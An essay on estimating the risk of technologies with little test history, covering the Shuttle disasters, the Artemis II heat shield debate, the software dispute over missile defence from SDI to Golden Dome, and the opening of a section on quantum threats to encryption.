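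Feynman also found that NASA's standards had slackened over time. At first, engineers could approve an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failure. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit. If anyone objected that this abandoned the factor of two, officials pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that is 1,900. But two other turbines that had run for 3,800 seconds or more had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Finally, officials argued that a crack was not a failure, because inspectors would find it before the blade broke. Feynman conceded that this might be true, but objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly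 enough for inspectors to find them in time.

He wanted NASA to propose schedules it could meet and to give the public honest figures for the risk, but he did not ask it to stop flying.

### Why NASA had stopped calculating the odds

The 1-in-100,000 figure persisted partly because NASA had largely given up probabilistic risk assessment, a method that would have cast doubt on it. An analyst using this method estimates the chance of an accident from the different ways it could happen. The analyst starts with one thing that could go wrong, such as a leak in a hydraulic line, and works out what else would have to fail before the crew died. Suppose the line leaks on 1 flight in 100, the backup then fails 1 time in 20, and the pilots then fail to land 1 time in 5. The chance of losing the crew this way is 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/5, or 1 in 10,000. The analyst repeats this for every other sequence of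 failures and adds up the results.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if one cause can produce several of the failures. Each joint in the Shuttle's boosters had two O-rings. If each ring failed on 1 flight in 100, independently of the other, both would fail on 1 flight in 10,000. But cold stiffens both rings at once. If the second ring failed half the time when the first did, both would fail on 1 flight in 200.

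Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, blames the disaster on a decision during the Apollo Moon programme of the 1960s. By one early estimate, 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely, and a NASA assessment put the chance of success below 5 per cent. The agency's administrator feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm and ended the risk analysis. When Apollo succeeded, its managers concluded that careful design mattered, not statistics. Working without risk estimates, the Shuttle's designers left out a launch escape system, chose solid boosters over more reliable rockets, and put the crew beside the boosters, whereas Apollo had put them on top.

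The Apollo estimate was badly wrong, at least for the spacecraft that flew. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon did so and came home. If each had had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of a record that good would have been about 1 in 10 million. Jones attributes the success to the extraordinary effort people made once they knew how dangerous the missions were, and if so, the estimate was useful because it frightened them. The administrator had reason to distrust the number, but he could have told his analysts to revise it as the design improved. It is less certain that a risk assessment would have saved the Shuttle's crews. Congress and the White House kept the budget tight, and an analyst in the 1970s might well have missed the sequences of events that destroyed the two orbiters.

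### What NASA calculated in hindsight

After *Challenger*, NASA resumed probabilistic risk assessment. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), written at the Johnson Space Center as the Shuttle was retiring, used the agency's latest model, informed by 30 years of flights, to estimate the risk of earlier missions. It found that the risk had fallen in steps rather than steadily with experience. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the largest dangers, and it fell substantially only after the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents had revealed them.

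*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) puts the chance of losing the crew at about 1 in 12 on the first Shuttle flight and about 1 in 90 on the last flights. By its estimates, redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40 per cent. The risk rose by about 80 per cent in the late 1990s, after NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the external fuel tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Changes after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003 cut it by about 35 per cent.

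By this estimate, even the engineers who told Feynman the risk was 1 in 100 were far too optimistic. If the risk was 1 in 12 on each of the first 24 flights, NASA had about a 12 per cent chance of completing them all without losing a crew.

The 1 in 12 figure relies on knowledge that nobody had in 1981. To see what a careful analyst could have calculated at the time, Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, a detailed assessment would have found only about a fifth of the real risk, or roughly 1 in 60. That is a poor estimate, but still more than 1,500 times the managers' figure.

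Other technologies show a similar gap. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation, but the world's commercial reactors had three in about 15,000 years, or one in 5,000. The initial risk of the early Soviet rockets in the Soyuz family was about ten times what analysts could have estimated from known problems, and the initial risk of the American Atlas was about three times. The Delta rocket showed almost no gap. Its engineers had started from an older rocket, Thor, whose early failures had already revealed the unexpected problems, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues therefore recommend adding a margin for unknown dangers to the calculated risk, with a larger margin for newer designs.

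### Two losses in 135 flights

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters with their crews. If every flight had the same chance *p* of disaster, the probability of exactly two losses would be

(135 × 134 / 2) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)¹³³.

At *p* = 1/100, the probability of this record is about 0.24. At *p* = 1/100,000, it is about 0.0000009, or less than one in a million. The record is roughly 260,000 times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers'. Each loss is 1,000 times more probable on the engineers' figure, so the two together are a million times more probable. The 133 safe flights are somewhat more probable on the managers' figure, which reduces the ratio to roughly 260,000.

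The 24 safe flights before the *Challenger* accident were almost no help in choosing between the two risk estimates. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 79 per cent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and nearly 100 per cent if it is 1 in 100,000. A manager who cited those flights to support the 1 in 100,000 figure had evidence that favoured it by about 1.3 to 1. This arithmetic supports Feynman's complaint about relying on past success.

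A constant risk of 1 in 50 would fit the record about as well as 1 in 100, and the risk was not constant anyway, so the record doesn't establish 1 in 100 as the right answer. But no plausible adjustment would make the managers' figure fit.

### Safety staff after Columbia

On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke apart as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing another crew of seven. At launch, a piece of foam from the external tank had made a hole in the front edge of the left wing, and hot gas entered through it during re-entry. Foam had hit orbiters on many earlier flights without disaster. Managers took those flights as proof of safety, as they had before the *Challenger* accident seventeen years earlier, and had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

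The accident board found that NASA's safety staff relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. NASA then gave senior engineers and safety officers a "technical authority" separate from the programme managers' chain of command. These engineers and officers can refuse to approve a departure from a technical standard, and can take a dispute with a manager as high as NASA's administrator. NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists can run their own tests and analyses of a programme's problems.

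Congress strengthened the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body it had created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* explains that since the *Columbia* accident the panel has had to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA. It must examine the agency's management and safety culture, and whether the agency is following the accident board's recommendations. Its findings can embarrass NASA, but it has no power to stop a launch.

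The engineers' independence also depends on funding and keeping experienced people. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems*, the panel named freedom from cost and schedule pressure as one of four principles for technical authority. The panel worried that leadership changes, departing staff and uncertain budgets could weaken NASA's oversight.

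### The damaged heat shield on Artemis I

Orion is the capsule NASA built to take people back to the Moon in its Artemis programme. Its heat shield is 5 metres wide and covered in 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away evenly on the way back. In December 2022 an uncrewed Orion returned from the Artemis I test flight with charred material missing in more than 100 places. Some of the holes were more than 2.5 centimetres deep, in blocks about 4 centimetres thick.

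The public first saw pictures of the damage in May 2024, when NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, released them. Its report, *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), also described unexpected melting around the bolts that had joined the capsule to the module behind it.

In December 2024 NASA announced the cause. To reach a distant landing site accurately, Orion had made a "skip entry", dipping into the atmosphere to slow down, rising, and then descending for good. Avcoat gives off gas as it heats. Between the two dips, the heating was strong enough to keep producing gas but too mild to form the porous char that normally lets the gas escape. Pressure built up inside the blocks until they cracked and pieces came off.

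Engineers had simulated the skip on the ground before the flight and had not seen this problem. NASA says this was because the tests used much stronger heating than Orion later encountered. The stronger heat formed porous char quickly and so did less damage. After the flight, engineers recreated the actual conditions in a test chamber and reproduced the cracking. They also found that the few patches of the Artemis I shield that had been porous from the start had not cracked. These results are good evidence for the diagnosis.

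They were bad news for the next flight, because workers had already fitted Artemis II's shield before Artemis I flew, and it had no porous patches. Krishna (2026) explains in *Artemis II's last test* that NASA had made the shield less porous so that it would be easier to test how firmly the blocks were stuck to the capsule. A new shield would have caused a long delay to a programme that was already late.

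NASA kept Orion's heat shield but changed the reentry path for Artemis II. The capsule would enter the atmosphere more steeply and make a much smaller skip, so it would spend less time in the mild heating that had caused the trouble. This cut the maximum distance Orion could fly between entering the atmosphere and landing from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left fewer landing sites to choose from if the weather turned bad.

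### Camarda's objections

Charles Camarda was a research scientist at NASA for two decades before he became an astronaut, and he flew on the first Shuttle mission after *Columbia*. He accepted that trapped gas had cracked the Avcoat but doubted that NASA could predict how the cracks would develop. He called the plan to put people on Artemis II crazy.

In the open letter *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda (2026) concentrates on a computer program called the Crack Indication Tool. It estimates when Avcoat will start to crack but not how far a crack will grow, and that growth could open a hole. Engineers calibrated the tool on samples 10 to 15 centimetres wide, and Camarda doubts that the results apply to a curved shield 5 metres across, which also has to withstand vibration, air pressure and damp. Avcoat's permeability to gas can vary more than a thousandfold within one block. The tool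 reminds him of Crater, a program that engineers used during *Columbia*'s last flight to judge the damage from a piece of foam. By his count, that piece was thousands of times larger than the pieces on which Crater's formula was based.

He also disputed the reasoning behind the new route. NASA blamed the lull between the two dips for the damage, but he pointed to a chart in a report by the agency's Engineering and Safety Center showing that 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first dip. He concluded that changing the route would do little to prevent damage on Artemis II.

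The manager of the Orion programme told reporters in March 2023 that the heat shield had "a significant amount of margin" left. Camarda answered that nobody can claim a margin without understanding how the shield fails, the same argument Feynman had made about the Shuttle's O-rings.

Camarda also complained about how NASA treats people who disagree. He wrote that he had only a day to read hundreds of pages before a meeting at NASA headquarters on 8 January 2026. Jared Isaacman, the new administrator, told a television station that he had called the meeting to hear dissenting opinions, but Camarda recalled him opening it by saying that the decision was final. Camarda found in one document that a 2019 ground test had already produced cracking and lost pieces, which the programme had dismissed, and a NASA official told him that hindsight is 20/20.

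Camarda wanted NASA to fly the new route without a crew first and to do a fuller computer analysis that treated the heating, the gas and the stresses in the material together. NASA lists such "multi-physics analysis" among the work that its Engineering and Safety Center supported or led, but Camarda said that only one retired researcher had done it properly, and that even this researcher's analysis could not predict when pieces would break off. No amount of extra computing available in early 2026 would have met Camarda's standard, so in practice NASA could either fly without a crew first or fly a crew with an uncertainty that nobody could remove.

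### Why Olivas changed his mind

Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent team that NASA appointed to review its investigation. He too had serious doubts about flying a crew until the meeting of 8 January. Afterwards he supported the flight, though he still called the shield "deviant" and expected it to crack. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that the Crack Indication Tool persuaded Olivas because its predictions agreed with laboratory tests on Avcoat and it correctly reproduced the conditions in which the Artemis I shield had cracked.

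Feynman would have wanted more than that, since the Shuttle's erosion model also agreed with the measurements that analysts had used to build it. But Olivas had a second reason that did not depend on the tool. NASA had studied what would happen if large pieces of the shield came off completely. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* quotes a press account in which engineers informally called this study "What if we're wrong". They exposed the composite base under the Avcoat to intense heat for between 10 seconds and 10 minutes, and concluded that even if an entire block came off, the structure would hold and the crew would survive.

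Shuttle managers had not tested what would happen if their O-ring model was wrong, so this test was a real improvement. Its weakness, as pointed out by Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had volunteered on an advisory team for the investigation, was that nobody had put the composite structure there as a backup, so its presence was lucky. Camarda thought NASA had brought out the test in desperation. Scotti did not fear for the crew but called the risk moderate rather than low.

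The two former astronauts had also seen different amounts of evidence. Olivas told Krishna that NASA had let him go anywhere, see anything and have independent tests done, and that this openness had reassured him. Camarda saw what he could read in a day. This difference could explain part of their disagreement even if both men were reasonable. Camarda also wrote that one member of the review team, whom he did not name, had at first refused to fly on Artemis II and then changed his mind. Camarda's explanation was that such changes of mind are common when people hear a lot of confirming evidence and very little dissent.

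The only published odds of a heat shield failure came from Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer who had taken no part in NASA's investigation. Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* quoted him as putting the chance at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. Apollo's capsules had also used Avcoat, but Apollo's engineers had packed it into a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells. Pope thought that by changing to large blocks, NASA had made new dangers possible in a material it believed it knew. The Delta and Soyuz histories give his argument some support, since new designs tend to bring surprises even when their parts or materials are old. However, his figures are one expert's judgement, and the higher is ten times the lower.

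With four people on board, a 1 in 20 chance of losing the crew means 0.2 expected deaths, and a 1 in 1,000 chance means 0.004. Someone who believed the first figure would therefore expect an uncrewed test flight that removed the danger to save 50 times as many lives as someone who believed the second. Both sides wanted people to go to the Moon, and NASA had already accepted two delays to study the heat shield. The two sides disagreed about whether the remaining risk was large enough to justify another delay.

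### The flight and the inspection

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and landed safely in the Pacific on 10 April. NASA (2026) reported within weeks that Orion had lost fewer and smaller pieces of char than on Artemis I, and that this matched ground tests done after the earlier flight.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel gave the first public count of damage sites on the heat shield. Its members reviewed NASA's findings at the agency's Ames Research Center in California, and at the panel's public meeting on 31 August, panel member Paul Hill called the shield's condition "highly satisfying". *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), an Ars Technica report, gives his figures as approximately nine damage sites on Artemis II and more than 100 on Artemis I. In October NASA (2026) published exact counts of nine and 103.

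The two counts are not independent, because Hill was describing NASA's own results. He had also led the independent review that endorsed NASA's diagnosis in 2024, and Camarda had accused him of telling the review team in advance to leave dissenting opinions out of its report. Still, the difference between nine and 103 is too large to attribute to a lenient inspector, and photographs that Navy divers took shortly after landing also showed a shield in much better condition.

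The safe return alone says very little about the risk. Suppose someone was evenly split before the flight between two possibilities, a 1 in 20 chance of failure, which is within Pope's range, and a 1 in 1,000 chance, standing in for NASA's confidence. A safe flight had a probability of 0.95 on the first and 0.999 on the second. The belief in 1 in 20 should therefore move from 50 per cent to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.999) = 0.487,

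or about 49 per cent. It would take 59 safe flights in a row to bring it below 5 per cent, and Orion is unlikely to make that many in this design. Even at Pope's worst figure of 1 in 5, the crew would have come home four times out of five.

The inspection is much stronger evidence than the safe return, because the two sides had made different predictions about the shield. NASA had predicted some damage but far less than before, while Camarda had predicted that the new route would make little difference. If the new route had prevented only the damage that came after the first dip, and the damage sites had followed the same pattern as the larger pieces, about 40 to 45 sites should have remained. There were nine, on a shield that was less porous than the first one. Suppose the same evenly split person had given a count this low an 80 per cent chance if the risk was 1 in 1,000, and a 20 per cent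 chance if it was 1 in 20. The count and the safe return together would lower the person's belief in the 1 in 20 risk from 50 per cent to about 19 per cent. The 80 and 20 per cent figures are invented, but any reasonable choice would change the person's belief much more than the safe return does.

The flight is strong evidence against Camarda's argument about the route and supports NASA's account of the cause. It barely affects his argument about crack growth, because nine small holes show that cracking was rare on the new route, but not that engineers could have predicted how far a bad crack would spread.

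NASA has said since the flight that the shield performed as expected and that the shorter route reduced cracking and char loss about tenfold. Its engineers are still taking samples from the shield and comparing its shape before and after the flight. Hill expects the more porous Avcoat NASA is making for later missions to prevent char loss and restore much of the lost range.

Before the landing, Camarda told Wattles that he thought the crew would probably return unharmed, and that he most feared a safe return would convince NASA's leaders they had decided well. Olivas agreed with him on this point and said that people who get lucky sometimes mistake their luck for skill.

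Artemis II's heat shield performed very well, but NASA will not fly it again. NASA plans to launch Artemis III with the new Avcoat in 2027, but *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire* points out that the mission will stay in Earth orbit and its return will probably be gentler. Unless NASA flies a test without a crew, the new material may first face the heat of a return from the Moon on a crewed flight.

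## Missile defence: the danger of a system that may not work

NASA's engineers learned about Orion's heat shield by flying it and inspecting the damage. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defence that nobody could have tested like this, because its first full trial would have been a nuclear war. He asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars.

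Critics said that the shield would let some missiles through and also that building it would be dangerous. Both claims can be true, because a defence that doesn't work can still cause harm if people act as though it does.

### What the software had to do

A long-range missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases a carrier. The carrier sends about ten warheads, possibly with decoys, on separate paths. The warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Once they re-enter the atmosphere, the defence may have only 40 seconds to hit them. SDI's planners wanted weapons for every stage, some on satellites and some on the ground.

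Computers would have run nearly all of the defence. They would have had to detect the launch, work out where the missiles came from and were going, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons, aim the weapons and check whether each shot had worked, all with whatever satellites happened to be overhead. The Eastport Study Group, a panel of computer scientists advising the SDIO, estimated in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that a weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres would cover about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles rose from one place, 39 of every 40 armed satellites would be too far away to fire at them during launch.

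### Parnas's resignation

David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for the US Navy for years, including on the A-7 attack aircraft, joined the panel in 1985. The New York Times (1985) reported that he began to have doubts after the panel's first meeting and that he did not object to weapons in general. He resigned on 28 June and sent the SDIO eight short essays, which journals soon published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

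He began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a lorry slightly heavier than usual crosses a bridge, the bridge bends slightly more. A program, by contrast, can handle one input correctly and fail completely on a slightly different one. Engineers can test a simple switching device in every possible state, but a large program has far too many states. Just 50 independent yes-or-no conditions give about 1.1 million billion combinations, and a computer testing a million a second would need 36 years to try them all.

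Programmers therefore make software dependable by trial and error, which Parnas argued was impossible for missile defence. To write software that recognised warheads, they would need to know what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like to the sensors, and the Soviet Union could change them on the day of the attack. Programmers also could not know which satellites, computers and communication links would survive the opening minutes. Some software keeps working when parts of a system fail, but Parnas had seen this only where engineers could predict the failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. Missile defence met none of these conditions.

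Realistic testing was impossible too. The military put even minor changes to aircraft software through ground and flight tests, and errors still turned up in combat. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix them, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. In a nuclear war lasting perhaps an hour, nobody would have time to find an error, let alone correct it.

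Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the system. This claim is narrower than saying the system was bound to fail, and harder to refute, because an untested program might happen to work.

He also doubted that better methods would solve the problem. Since 1977 he had been rewriting one of the Navy's programs with the best techniques academics could offer. The job was supposed to take two to four years and was still going on in 1985. The techniques reduced errors, but they worked best for people who had built something similar before, and nobody had built anything like SDI. The programs he had seen mathematically proved correct were well under 500 lines long, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which nobody could write with confidence for SDI. Programmers can now prove much larger programs correct, but the proofs still depend on having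 the right specification.

Some people told Parnas they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. He asked whether that was honest to the taxpayers, who had been offered a missile defence. He also doubted that the Pentagon was good at choosing research.

### The case for a decentralised design

The rest of the panel, reporting in December 1985, agreed with Parnas that managing the battle was the hardest part of SDI and that nobody could test the whole system short of a war. But they thought the necessary software was feasible within several years if the designers changed the system to suit the software. Contractors had been choosing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an accessory that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total.

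The Eastport group preferred a loose network in which small groups of satellites would operate largely on their own. A central authority would still give the orders, but no central computer would track every object and assign every shot. The group estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent, for example by stopping about 600 warheads instead of 500. Giving up that gain would let engineers test the system's parts separately.

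The group compared this with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody has ever launched all at once. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect roughly 80 per cent of the force to do so, since one missile's malfunction doesn't usually cause another's.

*Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI, likewise argued that many small computers would be less vulnerable than one large program. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system and knew how badly large software projects could go, also thought the software could be built. But in December 1985, Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* warned that making the software reliable might be impossible.

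The decentralised design was a good reply to the claim that only a full-scale test could justify confidence, but it relied on the parts failing independently. The Shuttle's two O-rings show how that assumption can fail. Suppose there are 50 groups of satellites, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, there is practically no chance of losing more than half of them. If they all run the same program, and a new kind of decoy has a 10 per cent chance of defeating it, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing all 50. The average loss is five groups in both cases. An attacker would also choose decoys to mislead the defence, whereas a missile silo doesn't change its appearance to mislead the missile aimed at it.

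Parnas complained that nobody on the panel had built real battle-management software and that every member stood to profit if SDI continued. His complaints gave outsiders a reason to check the panel's reasoning, but they were not evidence that a decentralised design would fail.

### What the physicists and Congress's analysts concluded

The American Physical Society, the professional body of American physicists, spent 18 months studying the lasers and particle beams that SDI might use. Its *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* came out in April 1987. According to The Scientist's *APS: Star Wars 'A Decade or More Away'*, the main finding was that the technology would have to improve by factors of between 100 and more than a million. The physicists thought it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to find out whether such weapons could work. Canavan,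 Bloembergen and Patel (1987) argued over whether this was too pessimistic in *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study*. Gregory Canavan, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had written a 70-page critique. According to The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, the only technical challenges came from him and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory, both SDI scientists.

Congress had asked its research arm, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to study SDI, including the software. Parnas sat on the advisory panel, as did Charles Seitz, who had put the Eastport report together. The OTA's *SDI* (1988) was closer to Parnas's view. It found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real war, meaning that it would lose at least 90 per cent of its performance. It also noted that the long-distance telephone network had become dependable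 only after years of use and modification. SDIO officials replied that they could test the software adequately and that the military had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence system without complete tests.

The two sides also used different standards of success. Parnas judged the system against Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. The SDIO told OTA that it had never aimed for a leakproof shield, although many people thought it had. The SDIO wanted a first version that would make the result of a Soviet attack harder to predict, and OTA thought such a version might stop anywhere from a few to a modest fraction of the warheads.

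A defence that weak could still protect some things. In OTA's example, 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets, half of which have one warhead coming at them and half of which have three. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random, each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of getting through, and about 312 targets survive:

500 × ½ + 500 × (½)³ ≈ 312.

If the defence protects the lightly attacked targets first, it saves all 500 of them and has enough interceptors left to save 166 of the others, for a total of 666. This works for missile silos, because a country may need only some of them to retaliate. It is little use for a city, because an attacker could hit it with so many warheads in so many places that stopping a third or half of the warheads would probably not save it.

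### Why doubters still saw danger

Suppose a government builds a shield to stop 900 of 1,000 warheads. If the software fails as badly as OTA feared, the shield stops at most 90, and at least 910 arrive instead of 100. A president who had counted on losing only a few cities might have taken risks in a crisis that he or she would not have taken without the shield. This is the misplaced trust that the formula (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* was meant to count.

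But the formula leaves out harm that comes from an adversary's reaction. Soviet planners could have doubted the American shield and still built more warheads because they could not rule out that it worked. Suppose they wanted 500 warheads to get through and thought the shield might stop half. They would build 1,000. If the shield stopped only 5 per cent, 950 would get through, nearly twice as many as if the United States had built no shield.

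OTA's analysts considered several possible Soviet responses, including building more missiles, using nuclear weapons to destroy the satellites, and attacking the system before it was complete. They also warned that if both countries had such defences in orbit, each might see a great advantage in being the first to attack the other's. They found that the SDIO had not seriously studied that situation.

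Uncertainty could also make war less likely. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure whether the American defence would work, and a government that can't predict the result of an attack has another reason not to launch one. Which effect is larger depends on what the adversary wants. A defence of unknown quality may deter a country planning a surprise attack, but a country that mainly fears losing its ability to retaliate is more likely to build more weapons.

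The problem continued after the Cold War. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, expected an American plan to add 20 interceptors from 2028 to prompt a debate about stability with Russia and China, even though the interceptors were meant to stop North Korean missiles.

For this kind of harm, the adversary's estimate of *p* matters more than the researcher's. A sceptic in Washington who gave the shield a 1 per cent chance of working would therefore still have needed to ask what chance Moscow gave it.

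### The certainty trough

The people whose beliefs matter most often know the technology less well than others do. MacKenzie described his certainty trough in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of missile guidance. The people who designed and tested guidance systems knew how many assumptions lay behind the official accuracy figures. The people in the trough were the officers and officials who only used the figures, and they were surer of them. The doubters outside included supporters of rival technologies and people who distrusted the whole enterprise.

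Opponents of missiles did not necessarily oppose nuclear weapons. According to a reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), Barry Goldwater, the hawkish Republican candidate for president in 1964, preferred bombers and campaigned on his doubts about missiles' accuracy.

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, said that several studies suggested the pattern, but the evidence is mostly case studies. The Shuttle fits it well, since managers gave far lower odds of disaster than working engineers did. The interviews on animal organ transplants fit it partly, because the scientists sounded more certain when they were raising money. Climate modelling fits it less well. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen reported in 2005 that the people who built climate models were sometimes less alert to the models' flaws than other atmospheric scientists.

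SDI doesn't fit the trough neatly either. Parnas and the Eastport group all knew a great deal about software, yet they were confident rather than unsure. They reached opposite conclusions, and the trough can't show which side was right.

### Golden Dome

The United States never built the full SDI system, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, which favours missile defence, says that the country now has no defence against missiles during launch and only a very limited one against advanced missiles in space. It blames inconsistent priorities and funding.

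In January 2025 President Donald Trump, impressed by Israel's Iron Dome, ordered a defence of the whole United States against missiles from any country. In May he promised that the programme, by then called Golden Dome, would be "forever ending" the missile threat (quoted in Moric, 2025, *Dome of Delusion*). Iron Dome is weak evidence for that promise because it shoots down short-range rockets, which are much slower than intercontinental warheads.

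The American Physical Society returned to the subject in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long opposed such systems, summarises the society's findings on the existing interceptors, which hit warheads in space. The society did not expect them to become reliable within 15 years against anything beyond the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles, partly because an adversary can use countermeasures such as decoys.

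In April 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, promised that Golden Dome would be an "impenetrable shield", according to *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026). In May the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) said that even a system built to Trump's order would not be impenetrable, according to the Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

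General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion. The two cost estimates cover different periods and designs, so they can differ without either being wrong. But the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused to brief the CBO on the programme's design, which makes Guetlein's figure hard for outsiders to check.

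In September Guetlein described a much smaller first stage, in which the Pentagon would connect mostly existing equipment by 2028 to defend against an attack by a country such as North Korea or a surprise strike on America's leaders. More advanced technology would follow by 2035. A small attack is easier to stop and to rehearse for than the one SDI was supposed to face, so the new plan avoids some of Parnas's objections.

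The software is still hard for outsiders to judge because the Pentagon has released few details of its tests. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) quotes the programme's deputy director saying in November that its command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors". Guetlein had announced in August that 12 contractors had passed the first ground tests for interceptors in orbit. Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other firms from the group writing software to control the armed satellites, because they had not done well enough in the first stage. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* relayed that report and Guetlein's statement that he would not go ahead with the orbiting interceptors if they cost too much. The CBO thinks they would cost more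 than $700 billion, largely because, as in 1985, most of them would be in the wrong place at any given moment.

Michael also expects artificial intelligence to help build the system. Parnas dismissed the AI of his day, which followed rules of thumb that programmers had collected from experts. Today's systems write and check software far better than those programs could, but better programming can't reveal which decoys an enemy will use or provide a realistic test.

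Executive Gov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts the first attempt to destroy a missile in flight from orbit in 2029. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* notes that Congress's researchers asked in November 2026 how Russia and China might respond. If either country wants new missiles in service by 2035, it will probably have to start developing them before the 2029 test.

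## Quantum computers: replacing encryption before anyone knows if it is needed

Spies can record encrypted messages today and keep them until someone builds a quantum computer that can decrypt them. Nobody has built one large enough, and some physicists and mathematicians think nobody ever will. The American and British governments are replacing the encryption anyway. In 2024 the White House estimated that this would cost US federal agencies alone about $7.1 billion by 2035.

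### What a large quantum computer would break

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be tapping. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes. The product in a standard 2048-bit key has 617 digits. An ordinary computer would need many trillions of years to decrypt the message without the primes, according to Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*.

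In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a faster way for a quantum computer to recover the primes by using a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can divide successive powers of another number, such as 7, by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the cycle repeats. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4. Subtracting 1 from it gives 3 and adding 1 gives 5, which are the factors of 15. Larger numbers need an extra step or two, and some starting choices fail, but the method is the same.

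With a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Shor's algorithm puts the qubits into a combination that covers a huge number of powers at once, then makes the wrong cycle lengths cancel out, so a measurement will probably point to the right one.

A similar calculation breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other public-key system in wide use. Ciphers for people who already share a key are much safer. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) believes its approved ciphers of this kind are strong enough.

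Security agencies use the term "harvest now, decrypt later" for recording encrypted messages in order to decrypt them later. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of a bank that sends customers' passport pictures and face scans to another company for checking. Customers can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password.

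### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the problem to three numbers. Let *x* be the years a secret must last, *y* the years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone has a machine that can break it. You are too late if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

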